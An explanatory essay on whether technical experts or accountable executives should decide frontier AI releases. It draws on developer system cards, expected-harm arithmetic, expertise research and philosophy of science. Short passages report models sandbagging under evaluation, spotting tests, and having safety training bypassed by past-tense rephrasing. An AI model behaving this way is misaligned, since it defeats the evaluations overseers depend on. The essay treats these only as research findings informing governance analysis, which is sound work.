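# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model is released: technical experts or accountable executives

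## What a release decision is and who takes part in it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A release decision is the developer's choice to release such a model to the public, release it with limits, delay it or withhold it. Technical staff inform that decision by testing the model and estimating the harm it could do. Executives, under a board of directors, run the company and answer for its products. When technical staff and executives disagree, whose judgment prevails depends on the powers each group holds and when those powers apply between the end of training and public release.

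### From finished training to public access

In June 2026 the developer Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Readers can follow the steps of the release decision in order in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which it published alongside them to report tests and risks.

Capability tests came first. Anthropic's staff and outside testers wanted to know how much the model could help someone who intended harm, so for much of the biological and chemical testing they used a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some tests were automated. Others were uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. In a harmless substitute for weapons work, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the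 three pairs with a generalist biologist outperformed all three pairs with a specialist. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was small, but Anthropic considered the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence on one capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. This threshold was the ability to replace the scarce human expertise needed for novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of it, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

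Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They have different names because their safeguards, the measures that lower the chance of harm, are different. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are filters that detect requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and some other fields. When the filters detect such a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant filters, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners.

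Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from novel biological and chemical weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. It also thought a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

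At Anthropic, subject-matter experts write up their analysis of the findings, colleagues comment on it, and the file goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risk. That officer determines how the new model changes the company's published risk assessment. This determination concerns how dangerous the model is. Anthropic refers separately to its launch decision-making, to which outside testers' findings also contribute. Some companies add a step between this determination and the launch decision, in which a formal recommendation proposes a course of action based on the findings.

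Anthropic kept revising its safeguards and risk estimates after the June launch. Within two days of publishing the card, it had changed the behaviour of a new filter meant to stop the model from helping others build frontier models. By autumn 2026, in the card for the successor models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk of catastrophe from a model acting against its developer's intentions, from the "very low" that had supported the June release to "low". It cited recent incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

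### Choices between yes and no

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor to Mythos 5, in early 2026 shows how many options lie between full release and none. Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting its own staff use the model widely, because it worried that the model could damage its internal systems. Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work and did not sell it generally. The public got access to a model of this class later, with Fable 5, after what Anthropic described in its launch post as months of work on safeguards. Even then, the company set the filters so cautiously that they blocked some harmless requests.

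Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download have fewer ways to undo a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts such models into three zones. Green models can be released in full and red models are withheld. For yellow models, the framework proposes staged release, access for vetted researchers, or running the model on the developer's own servers while the evaluation of the weights continues. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, first to security partners, then to a wider group, and finally as downloadable weights. Because this account comes from the developer itself, it shows that staging is practical but provides little evidence of how well it worked.

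Developers sometimes withhold models, too. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Developers make some of the choices well before public release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers and lists nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Companies also often use their most advanced systems internally before outsiders see them. *Open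 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal use, and some researchers suspect that companies largely lack formal procedures for it.

### Assessing a risk and accepting it

Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, while risk acceptance means deciding that a residual risk is worth taking and answering for that decision. In the standard sequence that Ziosi and colleagues take from established risk management, analysts estimate the risk and the developer compares the estimate with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses again, until the risk is acceptable or it gives up on the release.

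Two people can agree on every estimate and still disagree about the release, because one will accept a risk that the other won't. Aviation separates estimating a risk from deciding how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit on catastrophic failures, which is less than one per billion flight hours. An aircraft maker's engineers have to show that a design meets this limit, but they don't choose it. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit for itself. Developers rely instead on capability thresholds, and crossing one may mean "do not release" at one company and "add safeguards" at another.

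Mythos Preview shows that a company can decide against a general release even when its policy permits one. Anthropic assessed the model under its scaling policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model from the general public, but the company did so because of what the model could do in cyberattacks.

Measuring risk and judging how much is tolerable are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. A tester who chooses which harms to look for, or who writes "low" instead of a number, has already made part of the judgment about what is tolerable. With numerical criteria, someone still makes that judgment, but earlier, when setting the threshold. xAI's policy, for example, allows deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test. Testers can measure whether a model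 meets that threshold, but whoever chose it had already decided how much risk to accept. Measurement is also becoming more subjective. Anthropic wrote of Mythos Preview that its judgments of capability increasingly rest on subjective assessment, because the model had reached the top of many of the tests with objective scores. That leaves more room for experts' values to influence an assessment and for an executive to doubt it.

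### Grades of authority

Authority over a release has four levels, ranging from advising to deciding. A board may also hold an override, which ranks above all four.

| Power | What the holder can do | What happens if the holder objects and management wants to release |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion | Management may go ahead without replying |
| Recommend formally | Submit a proposed decision, which management must consider before it decides | Management may go ahead, but has to reject the recommendation knowingly |
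| Veto | Stop a release that others want, without the power to order one | The release stops |
| Decide | Order a release, limit it, delay it or refuse it | The release stops, unless a higher body overrides |
| Override | Reverse a decision already made | The higher body can halt the release or withdraw the model |

Moving from a recommendation to a veto is the largest step, because the expert can then prevent a release rather than only make it awkward for management. A veto holder can cause needless delay but cannot force the release of a dangerous model. The value of an override depends on its timing, because a board that learns of a release afterward can still have a hosted model switched off but cannot recall published weights.

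Company policies do not always make clear how much authority each participant has. Among the policies METR collected in December 2025, Amazon's has the evaluation team report dangerous results to senior leaders, who make the go/no-go decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 10% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management, because the policy lists reviewers but gives nobody that role. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist, a technical expert. Naver, a South Korean company, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee, but a working group chooses which issues reach them. This gives the working group power too, because the board cannot rule on a danger it isn't told about. NVIDIA writes that its risk teams can "intervene" in product launch decisions, which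 could mean anything from advice to a veto.

Campos and colleagues argue that senior managers should make the risk decisions, a chief risk officer who isn't responsible for those decisions should advise and challenge the managers, and the board should oversee the managers. They separate these roles to address a conflict of interest, since a manager facing a deadline is poorly placed to be the only critic of the plan to meet it.

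### The simplest decision rule

Suppose that everyone's role is settled and someone has to choose. The simplest rule compares the benefit of release with the expected harm. Let B be the benefit, p the probability of serious harm, and L the size of the loss if that harm occurs. Release is justified if

B > p × L.

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even probability, B/L. If B = 1 and L = 100, in the same units, release is justified only if p is below 1%.

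Estimating the three quantities takes different kinds of knowledge. Testers know most about p. Estimating B and L means putting money, scientific progress and lives on one scale, and the formula doesn't specify whose gains and losses to count. B could be the company's revenue or the benefit to society, for example. A risk tolerance of the kind Campos and colleagues recommend leaves out B and caps the product of probability and severity over a period of time, so a large enough risk is unacceptable however useful the model is.

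The rule compares only releasing now with never releasing, but the developer can usually wait. Waiting loses some of the benefit but gives the developer time to build safeguards that lower p or run tests that estimate it more precisely. Releasing a model today may therefore be worse than releasing it two months later, even if it passes the rule today.

The rule also doesn't account for whether a mistake can be undone. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it as soon as problems appear, which limits L, and a developer that delayed too long can still release its model later. But a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, and users can remove the safeguards with modest further training and share the altered copy. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight models judged by the worst that a skilled and well-funded user could do with them, and held to stricter thresholds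 than hosted ones.

The value of p is also uncertain. In the example above, suppose that testers think 0.2% and 5% equally plausible. The average is 2.6%, well over the 1% limit, but an optimist could point to the lower figure and release the model. Real estimates are vaguer, because developers mostly publish words such as "low" instead of numbers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to add a safety margin to account for this uncertainty, and Ziosi and colleagues report that company policies often lack one. They also note that companies tend to accept risks one at a time. Several dangers, or several releases, can together exceed the limit even if each one is below it.

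### The two positions

The first view is that technical experts should decide. Its supporters think release should depend on how dangerous the model is, so they want the people best able to judge that danger to have the final word, or at least a veto that executives cannot override. Executives would still choose what to build, how to price it and when to propose a launch.

On the second view, executives and boards must hold the power to decide. Its supporters argue that a release decision involves weighing benefits, costs and risks that extend beyond any technical field, and they want it made by people whom owners, courts and the public can hold to account. Experts would assess the model, recommend what to do and have their objections heard by the company's top leaders. The executive could overrule the experts and would answer for the result, and the board could overrule the executive.

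At most developers, experts assess the model and make recommendations, and executives decide whether to release it. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

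## The case for leaving the decision to technical experts

Executives already make the decision at most developers, so supporters of expert control have to show what would improve if experts made it instead. They argue that testers understand the evidence better than executives do, that a company's interests favour release, and that some harms are permanent. Their case also depends on whether testers are good judges of the harm a model may do.

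### What testers know and executives don't

A test result tends to lose its caveats as it moves up a company. A team might run a trial with six volunteers, see a small gain in performance and suspect that better tools would have produced a larger one. The team might explain that suspicion over two pages, but the summary for the head of safety might include only a sentence about it, and the slide for the chief executive might just read "below threshold". Without anyone having lied, the executive would then believe that the company had shown the model to be safe, when the team knew only that one small trial had failed to show it to be dangerous. The people who ran the trial understand best what it does not show, so on this argument they should decide what to do about it.

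Research on expertise supports part of the case for leaving the decision to technical experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they found a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature. If experienced testers have similar knowledge, even a careful written report will leave some of it out. Kahneman and Klein add that organisations typically suppress doubts and objections gradually as they commit to a major plan, and a scheduled model launch is such a plan.

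Even so, this may be a reason to give testers better access to the decision-maker rather than let them make the decision. A company can send the full report to the board and have the testers present it. It can also hold what Klein calls a premortem, in which team members imagine that the project has ended in disaster, take two minutes to write down why, and read out their reasons, starting with the leader. Caveats can also be kept as findings are passed on, as those about the small crop-disease trial were in Anthropic's public card for Mythos 5.

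Supporters of expert control can reply that an executive may hear a caveat without being able to weigh it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if outsiders cannot assess its truth from what they know themselves, and he notes that outsiders also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. An executive may understand that testers used a version of the model without refusals, and still not know how reassuring that makes the result. This reply is strongest when executives lack technical training, and weaker at a company like Cohere, where the chief scientist makes the final decision.

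### Who gains and who pays

Companies may also judge a risk correctly and release the model anyway, because much of the harm would fall on other people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a market failure in which companies may have too little reason to spend money on preventing harm to third parties.

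In the earlier example, a release brought a benefit of 1 and risked a loss of 100, which made the break-even probability of serious harm 1%. Now let the company receive the whole benefit but bear only 10 of the loss, with the other 90 falling on outsiders. Its own break-even probability is 1/10, or 10%. Anywhere between 1% and 10%, the release is a good bet for the company and a bad one for society. At 5%, for example:

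- the company expects 1 − (0.05 × 10) = 0.5, a gain
- society as a whole expects 1 − (0.05 × 100) = −4, a loss

The gap grows with the size of the harm because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the company is worth 10 and the possible harm rises from 100 to 1,000, society's break-even probability falls to 0.1% while the company's stays at 10%. The company's financial incentive to be careful is therefore weakest, relative to the possible harm, for the catastrophes that safety policies are mainly about.

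The example does assume that the company keeps the whole benefit, when in practice users gain as well. If the company receives a share *a* of the benefit B and bears a share *s* of the loss L, its break-even probability is

(*a* × B) / (*s* × L).

The company is too willing to release a model when its share of the benefit, *a*, is larger than its share of the loss, *s*, and too cautious when *a* is smaller. If the total benefit were 20 and the company received 1, release would be worthwhile for society as long as the probability of harm was below 20%, but the company's threshold would still be 10%, so it would hold back some models that were worth releasing. For ordinary harms, the company could err in either direction. The argument for leaving the decision to experts holds up better for very large harms, because *s* shrinks towards zero as the loss grows beyond what the company is worth.

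Competition adds to the pressure to release. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Some companies also define the risk they will tolerate by how much a new model adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. This is sensible for one company, but if every company does it, each can treat its own contribution as small while the total risk keeps rising.

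Staff experts who own shares face the same pressures. Someone who owns a thousandth of the company gains 0.001 from the release and loses 0.01 if the harm occurs, so the break-even probability is again 10%. It is the same for any size of holding, so even a small shareholder has a financial reason to tolerate as much risk as the company does. Goldman offers some indirect evidence on how money affects expert judgment. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Part of the difference may come from which drugs the companies chose to study, and testing a drug is unlike testing a model, but the comparison is still a reason to ask who pays the expert.

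One reply is to change the terms of employment so that the experts who decide hold no shares and are protected from dismissal, or work for someone else. But an expert who gains nothing from a good release and takes the blame for a bad one has a personal incentive to refuse when there is even a small risk of a bad outcome, and so has reason to refuse nearly everything.

### Harm that nobody can undo

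A company can reverse a delay but not the publication of a model's weights, and even a hosted model can be hard to withdraw. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts everyone who depends on the model, and that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education. Some harms would also continue after a model was shut down, such as those from a pathogen that someone had already built with its help. Supporters conclude that when experts disagree, the most cautious informed judgment should carry the most weight.

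If the possible loss from releasing a model is a hundred times the benefit, a company should release it only when the probability of serious harm is below 1%. Suppose four of five testers put that probability at 0.2% and the fifth puts it at 6%. They would vote four to one for release, but their average estimate is 1.36%, so the company should hold the model back. Averaging estimates instead of counting votes gives a single well-informed pessimist a good deal of influence, and can change the decision without any special rule in favour of caution.

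Giving each expert a separate veto goes much further, and it would cause many false alarms. If ten experts review a safe model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one objects and blocks the release is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it took two objections to stop a release, the figure would fall to about 26%. Real reviewers look at much the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure for single vetoes would probably be lower than 65%, though still higher than if two objections were required. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a veto that a group holds, or that needs a second signature, than for one that the most worried expert can use alone. Delay also does permanent harm, since people who would have benefited from the model in the meantime never get that time back.

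### Do safety experts pass the tests of expertise?

Kahneman and Klein began with opposite attitudes to expert intuition but came to agree that it should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often work under such conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters do not. In a large study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists made long-term political forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted, because people who lack skill can feel just as sure.

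Testing a model's abilities meets these conditions fairly well. When a tester tries to get a model to break into a computer, the attack works or fails, and the tester can try something else the same afternoon. Judging whether a release will lead to a catastrophe meets them less well, because catastrophes are rare and may come long after the release, when the company has already replaced the model. Feedback can also mislead. If testers warn of a danger, the company adds filters and nothing happens, the filters may have worked or the warning may have been wrong. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and they consider it the normal condition. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Likewise, a tester with a good record of finding dangerous capabilities could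 gain undeserved authority on how much damage those capabilities will do.

Even the measurements of capability are less solid than they look. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave afterwards, and they give several reasons for it:

- Many benchmarks, or standard tests, don't measure what they are supposed to. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score.
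- In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. It has also become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.
- Similar scores can hide different behaviour. When researchers trained models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark results hardly changed.
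- Testers can't think of everything. Putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round some models' safety training.

Shortcuts make a model look more capable than it is and sandbagging makes it look less capable, so a developer can't correct for these errors by adding a fixed margin to every score. Bengio and colleagues also write that computer scientists cannot yet offer the robust, quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide.

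All this narrows the experts' advantage over executives but doesn't remove it, because executives rely on the same tests and know less about their faults. Goldman's account of expertise helps describe this advantage. An expert in the strong sense knows many of the true answers to the main questions in a field, while one in the weaker sense knows the state of the evidence and what other specialists make of it. Testers clearly qualify in the weaker sense, but few people have had the chance to show that they are experts in the strong sense on how much harm a release will cause.

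An outsider such as a board member still has to decide which experts to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence an outsider can use: the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree, credentials and ratings by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and past record. He thinks past record may be the best, because claims that only an expert can assess today often become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a board can check a tester's prediction that users will defeat a new filter within a month, but it has no such check on predictions of rare disasters. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a reply to Goldman and his successors, questions whether outsiders can reliably settle a conflict between experts by rating the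 experts' reliability.

### Who has judged AI progress well

On the pace of AI progress, at least, there is now a record to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, together with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were, for the most part, the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that anyone who took what they promised within six months, and expected it in six to 18, would have done pretty well. He includes his own misses:

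| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
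| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Other comparisons show forecasters doing better, or rank them differently. A 2022 tournament included 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Both beat educated members of the public, and both underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result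 was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because recent release decisions have depended heavily on the risk of cyberattacks.

Other people overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027* described very fast progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July 2026, their preliminary figure was 75%.

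Todd's ranking poses a problem for the view that experts should decide, because it ranks the executives who would lose the decision above AI researchers. But executives see unreleased models, so they have information that most outside researchers lack. They also have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, and when progress is rapid, such promises look like foresight whether or not they reflect skill.

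Forecasting capability is a different skill from judging harm. Even if a model can help with an attack, someone still has to attempt it, get past the safeguards and overcome the practical obstacles. If each step has a 10% probability, the chance of harm is 0.1%, and if each has a 30% probability, it is 2.7%. With a limit of 1%, two people who held these two estimates would make opposite decisions, even if they agreed entirely about what the model can do. The last step is especially uncertain for biological weapons, where Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

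The forecasting record shows that AI's capabilities can grow faster than its effects. Most of the forecasters who underestimated the technology, Todd among them, were right that it would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The tournament's most accurate forecasters also did not share a view of the greatest dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. A company therefore couldn't identify its best judge of catastrophic risk by choosing the person who forecasts benchmarks most accurately.

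### Divided, like-minded and specialised experts

Critics of expert control often point out that experts disagree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues, and the press summarised their answers as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure was disputed, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If the answer depends on which expert is chosen, whoever appoints the expert in effect makes the decision.

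Disagreement among experts is a weaker objection to letting a panel decide than to letting a single expert decide. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. That result comes from questions with short-term answers, so it is encouraging for estimates of capability but weaker evidence about estimates of catastrophe.

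A panel also loses much of its value if its members think alike, which is a danger among colleagues at one company. Goldman works through the probabilities. If a tester passes 90% of safe models and mistakenly passes 30% of dangerous ones, a pass triples the odds that a model is safe, raising a 50% probability of safety to 75%. A pass from a second, independent tester with the same accuracy triples the odds again, raising the probability to 90%. If the second tester repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 75%. Goldman shows that it also stays there if the second tester follows the first only some of the time, provided they are as likely to follow a wrong verdict as a correct one. Colleagues who share data, training and a manager probably fall between independence and repetition. The practical remedy is to have a second team, preferably outside the company, run its own tests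 before it sees the first team's results.

Specialisation is a harder problem. A biologist assesses whether the model could help someone make pathogens, a security researcher assesses whether it could help attack computers, and a third specialist studies whether it might act against its developer's intentions. If each finds a 0.5% chance of serious harm in their own area and applies the 1% limit, all three will approve the release. But the combined risk is about 1.5%, so the model should not be released. Bengio and colleagues report that risk analysis is widely thought more likely to catch problems when it includes independent review and people from several disciplines. Somebody still has to add up the specialists' estimates and compare the total with the benefits of release, and expertise in a single hazard does not prepare a person to do that.

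## The case for leaving the decision to executives and boards

Supporters of executive control argue that once the specialists have finished, someone still has to weigh the danger against the benefit. Tests can inform the probability of serious harm, but nobody can put figures on the benefit or the loss without deciding how much different people's gains and losses matter. Biologists and security researchers have no special training in how much risk other people should bear. The decision should therefore go, they conclude, to people who can weigh probability, benefit and loss together and whom others can hold to account for the result. In a company, those people are the executives and the board.

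### How one estimate can support opposite decisions

Suppose a company's experts have finished testing a model and put p, the probability of the loss, between 0.5% and 2%. They can't narrow the range further. The benefit of release, B, is 1. The table gives the expected net result, B − p × L, for three views of how large the loss, L, would be.

| Loss L | Break-even probability | Net result if p is 0.5% | Net result if p is 2% | What the estimates imply |
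|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | +0.9 | +0.6 | Every estimate favours release |
| 100 | 1% | +0.5 | −1 | The answer depends on which expert is right |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −4 | −19 | Every estimate forbids release |

The experts' disagreement about p affects the decision only when L is 100, because the break-even point then falls inside their range. If L is 20 or 1,000, resolving that disagreement wouldn't change the decision. More testing wouldn't settle a dispute between an executive who puts the loss at 20 and a director who puts it at 1,000.

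Those two people might even expect the same number of deaths in the worst case and still judge the risk differently, without either making a scientific mistake. One may count only the deaths, while the other may give extra weight to harm that falls on people who never agreed to the risk, or to a disaster so large that a society couldn't recover from it.

B and L depend partly on facts. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people an outbreak would kill, and an economist can estimate how much a model would add to output. A sensible executive would ask both. But the epidemiologist can't calculate how many deaths a given gain in output is worth, and the people who tested the model are usually neither epidemiologists nor economists. The example therefore gives a good reason not to let testers decide alone, but a weaker reason to let executives do so, since running a company doesn't teach anyone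 how to value a stranger's life either.

### Can testers leave values out of their reports?

The argument so far assumes that testers can estimate p without making value judgments. Philosophers of science have disputed this since the 1950s.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, uses Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel held that values are never evidence for a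 hypothesis, but that scientists need them to set the rule for how much evidence is enough.

On Rudner's view, a safety team that writes "safe to release" has already made part of the release decision. If the team is 95% sure that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, it has to judge whether a 5% chance of error is tolerable before writing that. The same 5% would hardly matter if the risk were a bad restaurant recommendation.

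Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject a hypothesis, because they can report how probable it is and let the people who use the result decide what to do. One finding may inform many decisions, and a mistake would do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. An AI company, for example, may use the same test results to decide whether its own staff can use a model, whether vetted partners can, and whether to publish the weights. A safety team that followed Jeffrey would report a probability, such as "between 0.5% and 2%", explain the evidence, and leave out the word "safe". The executives would then supply B and L.

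Jeffrey's division of labour is the best philosophical support for executive control, but Rudner had anticipated it. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Testers who write "between 0.5% and 2%" have judged the evidence good enough to exclude 3%, and that judgment could be wrong.

Douglas extends the objection to choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. She finds value judgments at three stages, and safety testing has a counterpart to each.

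Toxicologists have to choose a level of statistical significance, which is how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals must be before they count it as real. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms, which burden industry with needless regulation, but it misses more real effects, which leaves the public underprotected. Only a better study can reduce both errors, and Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats.

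A safety team must also choose how much risk of error to tolerate. Suppose a company requires a model to answer fewer than 5% of dangerous questions, and the model answers none of the 50 in a trial. A model that answered exactly 5% in the long run would still have about an 8% chance of answering none of the 50 (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). Two teams can read this result correctly and still disagree. A team that tolerates a 10% chance of error can declare the model below the limit, while one that tolerates only 5% would need at least 59 questions with no dangerous answers.

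In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that became central to regulation. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of female rat livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify all the abnormalities, so they put them to a majority vote. After their reading, Maine relaxed its rules on dioxin.

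Testers who grade a model's answers also have to judge borderline cases. Suppose they collect 200 replies to dangerous requests, of which 4 are clearly harmful and 10 contain vague advice that might help an attacker. The rate of harmful replies is 2% if they count the vague ones as harmless and 7% if they count them as harmful. If the limit is 5%, whether the model passes depends on how they grade the vague replies.

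Rats on the lowest dose in the Dow study had no significant increase in cancer. Some scientists took this as evidence that dioxin is harmless below some threshold. Others replied that the study couldn't have detected a rise of one percentage point with only 50 rats at each dose. Small trials of AI models have the same limitation, and a difference of one percentage point in p can reverse the decision when L is 100 times B.

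Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh the consequences of error when they make such choices. The people who later use the results can't weigh those consequences for the scientists, because they never see most of the choices. She doesn't allow scientists to read the result they want into the evidence, and she supports hiding from pathologists which animals received a dose. Hiding this wasn't fully possible with the Dow slides, because the livers of the heavily dosed rats had other visible damage.

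In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise on policy, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Safety teams face the same problem. If the company's template offers only "low", "moderate" and "high", a tester who believes that p lies between 0.5% and 2% has to choose one by deciding whether it would be worse to alarm the executives needlessly or to reassure them wrongly.

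A report that followed Douglas's argument would therefore list the testers' choices, state whether each one made the model look safer or more dangerous, and show how different choices would change the result. Executives could also give instructions in advance, such as counting borderline answers as harmful, which would return some of the value judgments to the people accountable for the release. Instructions can't cover everything, since testers, like the pathologists, will meet ambiguities that nobody foresaw. Experts will go on making many small value judgments whoever signs the release. The case for executive control is weaker as a result, but it still holds because executives make the largest judgment and can inspect the smaller ones.

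### Someone to answer for the result

Supporters of executive control also argue that a release needs an identifiable person who answers for it. They can draw on the German sociologist Max Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, which contrasts officials with political leaders. Weber held that an official who thinks an order is wrong should object but, if his superior insists, should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. He argued that a political leader's honour lies in taking personal responsibility for his actions, and that the leader cannot pass this responsibility to anyone else.

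In a company that followed Weber's model, testers would state their objections, and the chief executive would make the decision and take the blame if it was a bad one. If testers made the decision, executives could push for an early launch, cut the time for tests, and then say that the safety team had approved the release. Executives set the budgets and deadlines either way, so it seems right that they should answer for the results.

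Weber's ideal official is an uncomfortable example for safety staff, though. Few people would admire a tester who expected a catastrophe, objected once and then worked diligently to launch the model. Weber was also writing about administrations that would fall apart if every official followed their own convictions, whereas a company can survive a delayed product.

In a 1980 article, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses people only if they weren't negligent in failing to find out. He rejected two common alternatives. Holding the leader solely responsible is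 often unfair, because they may not have known about or controlled what happened lower down. It can also become a ritual in which the leader publicly accepts responsibility but faces no consequences. Blaming the whole organisation spreads responsibility so thinly that no individual has to answer for anything.

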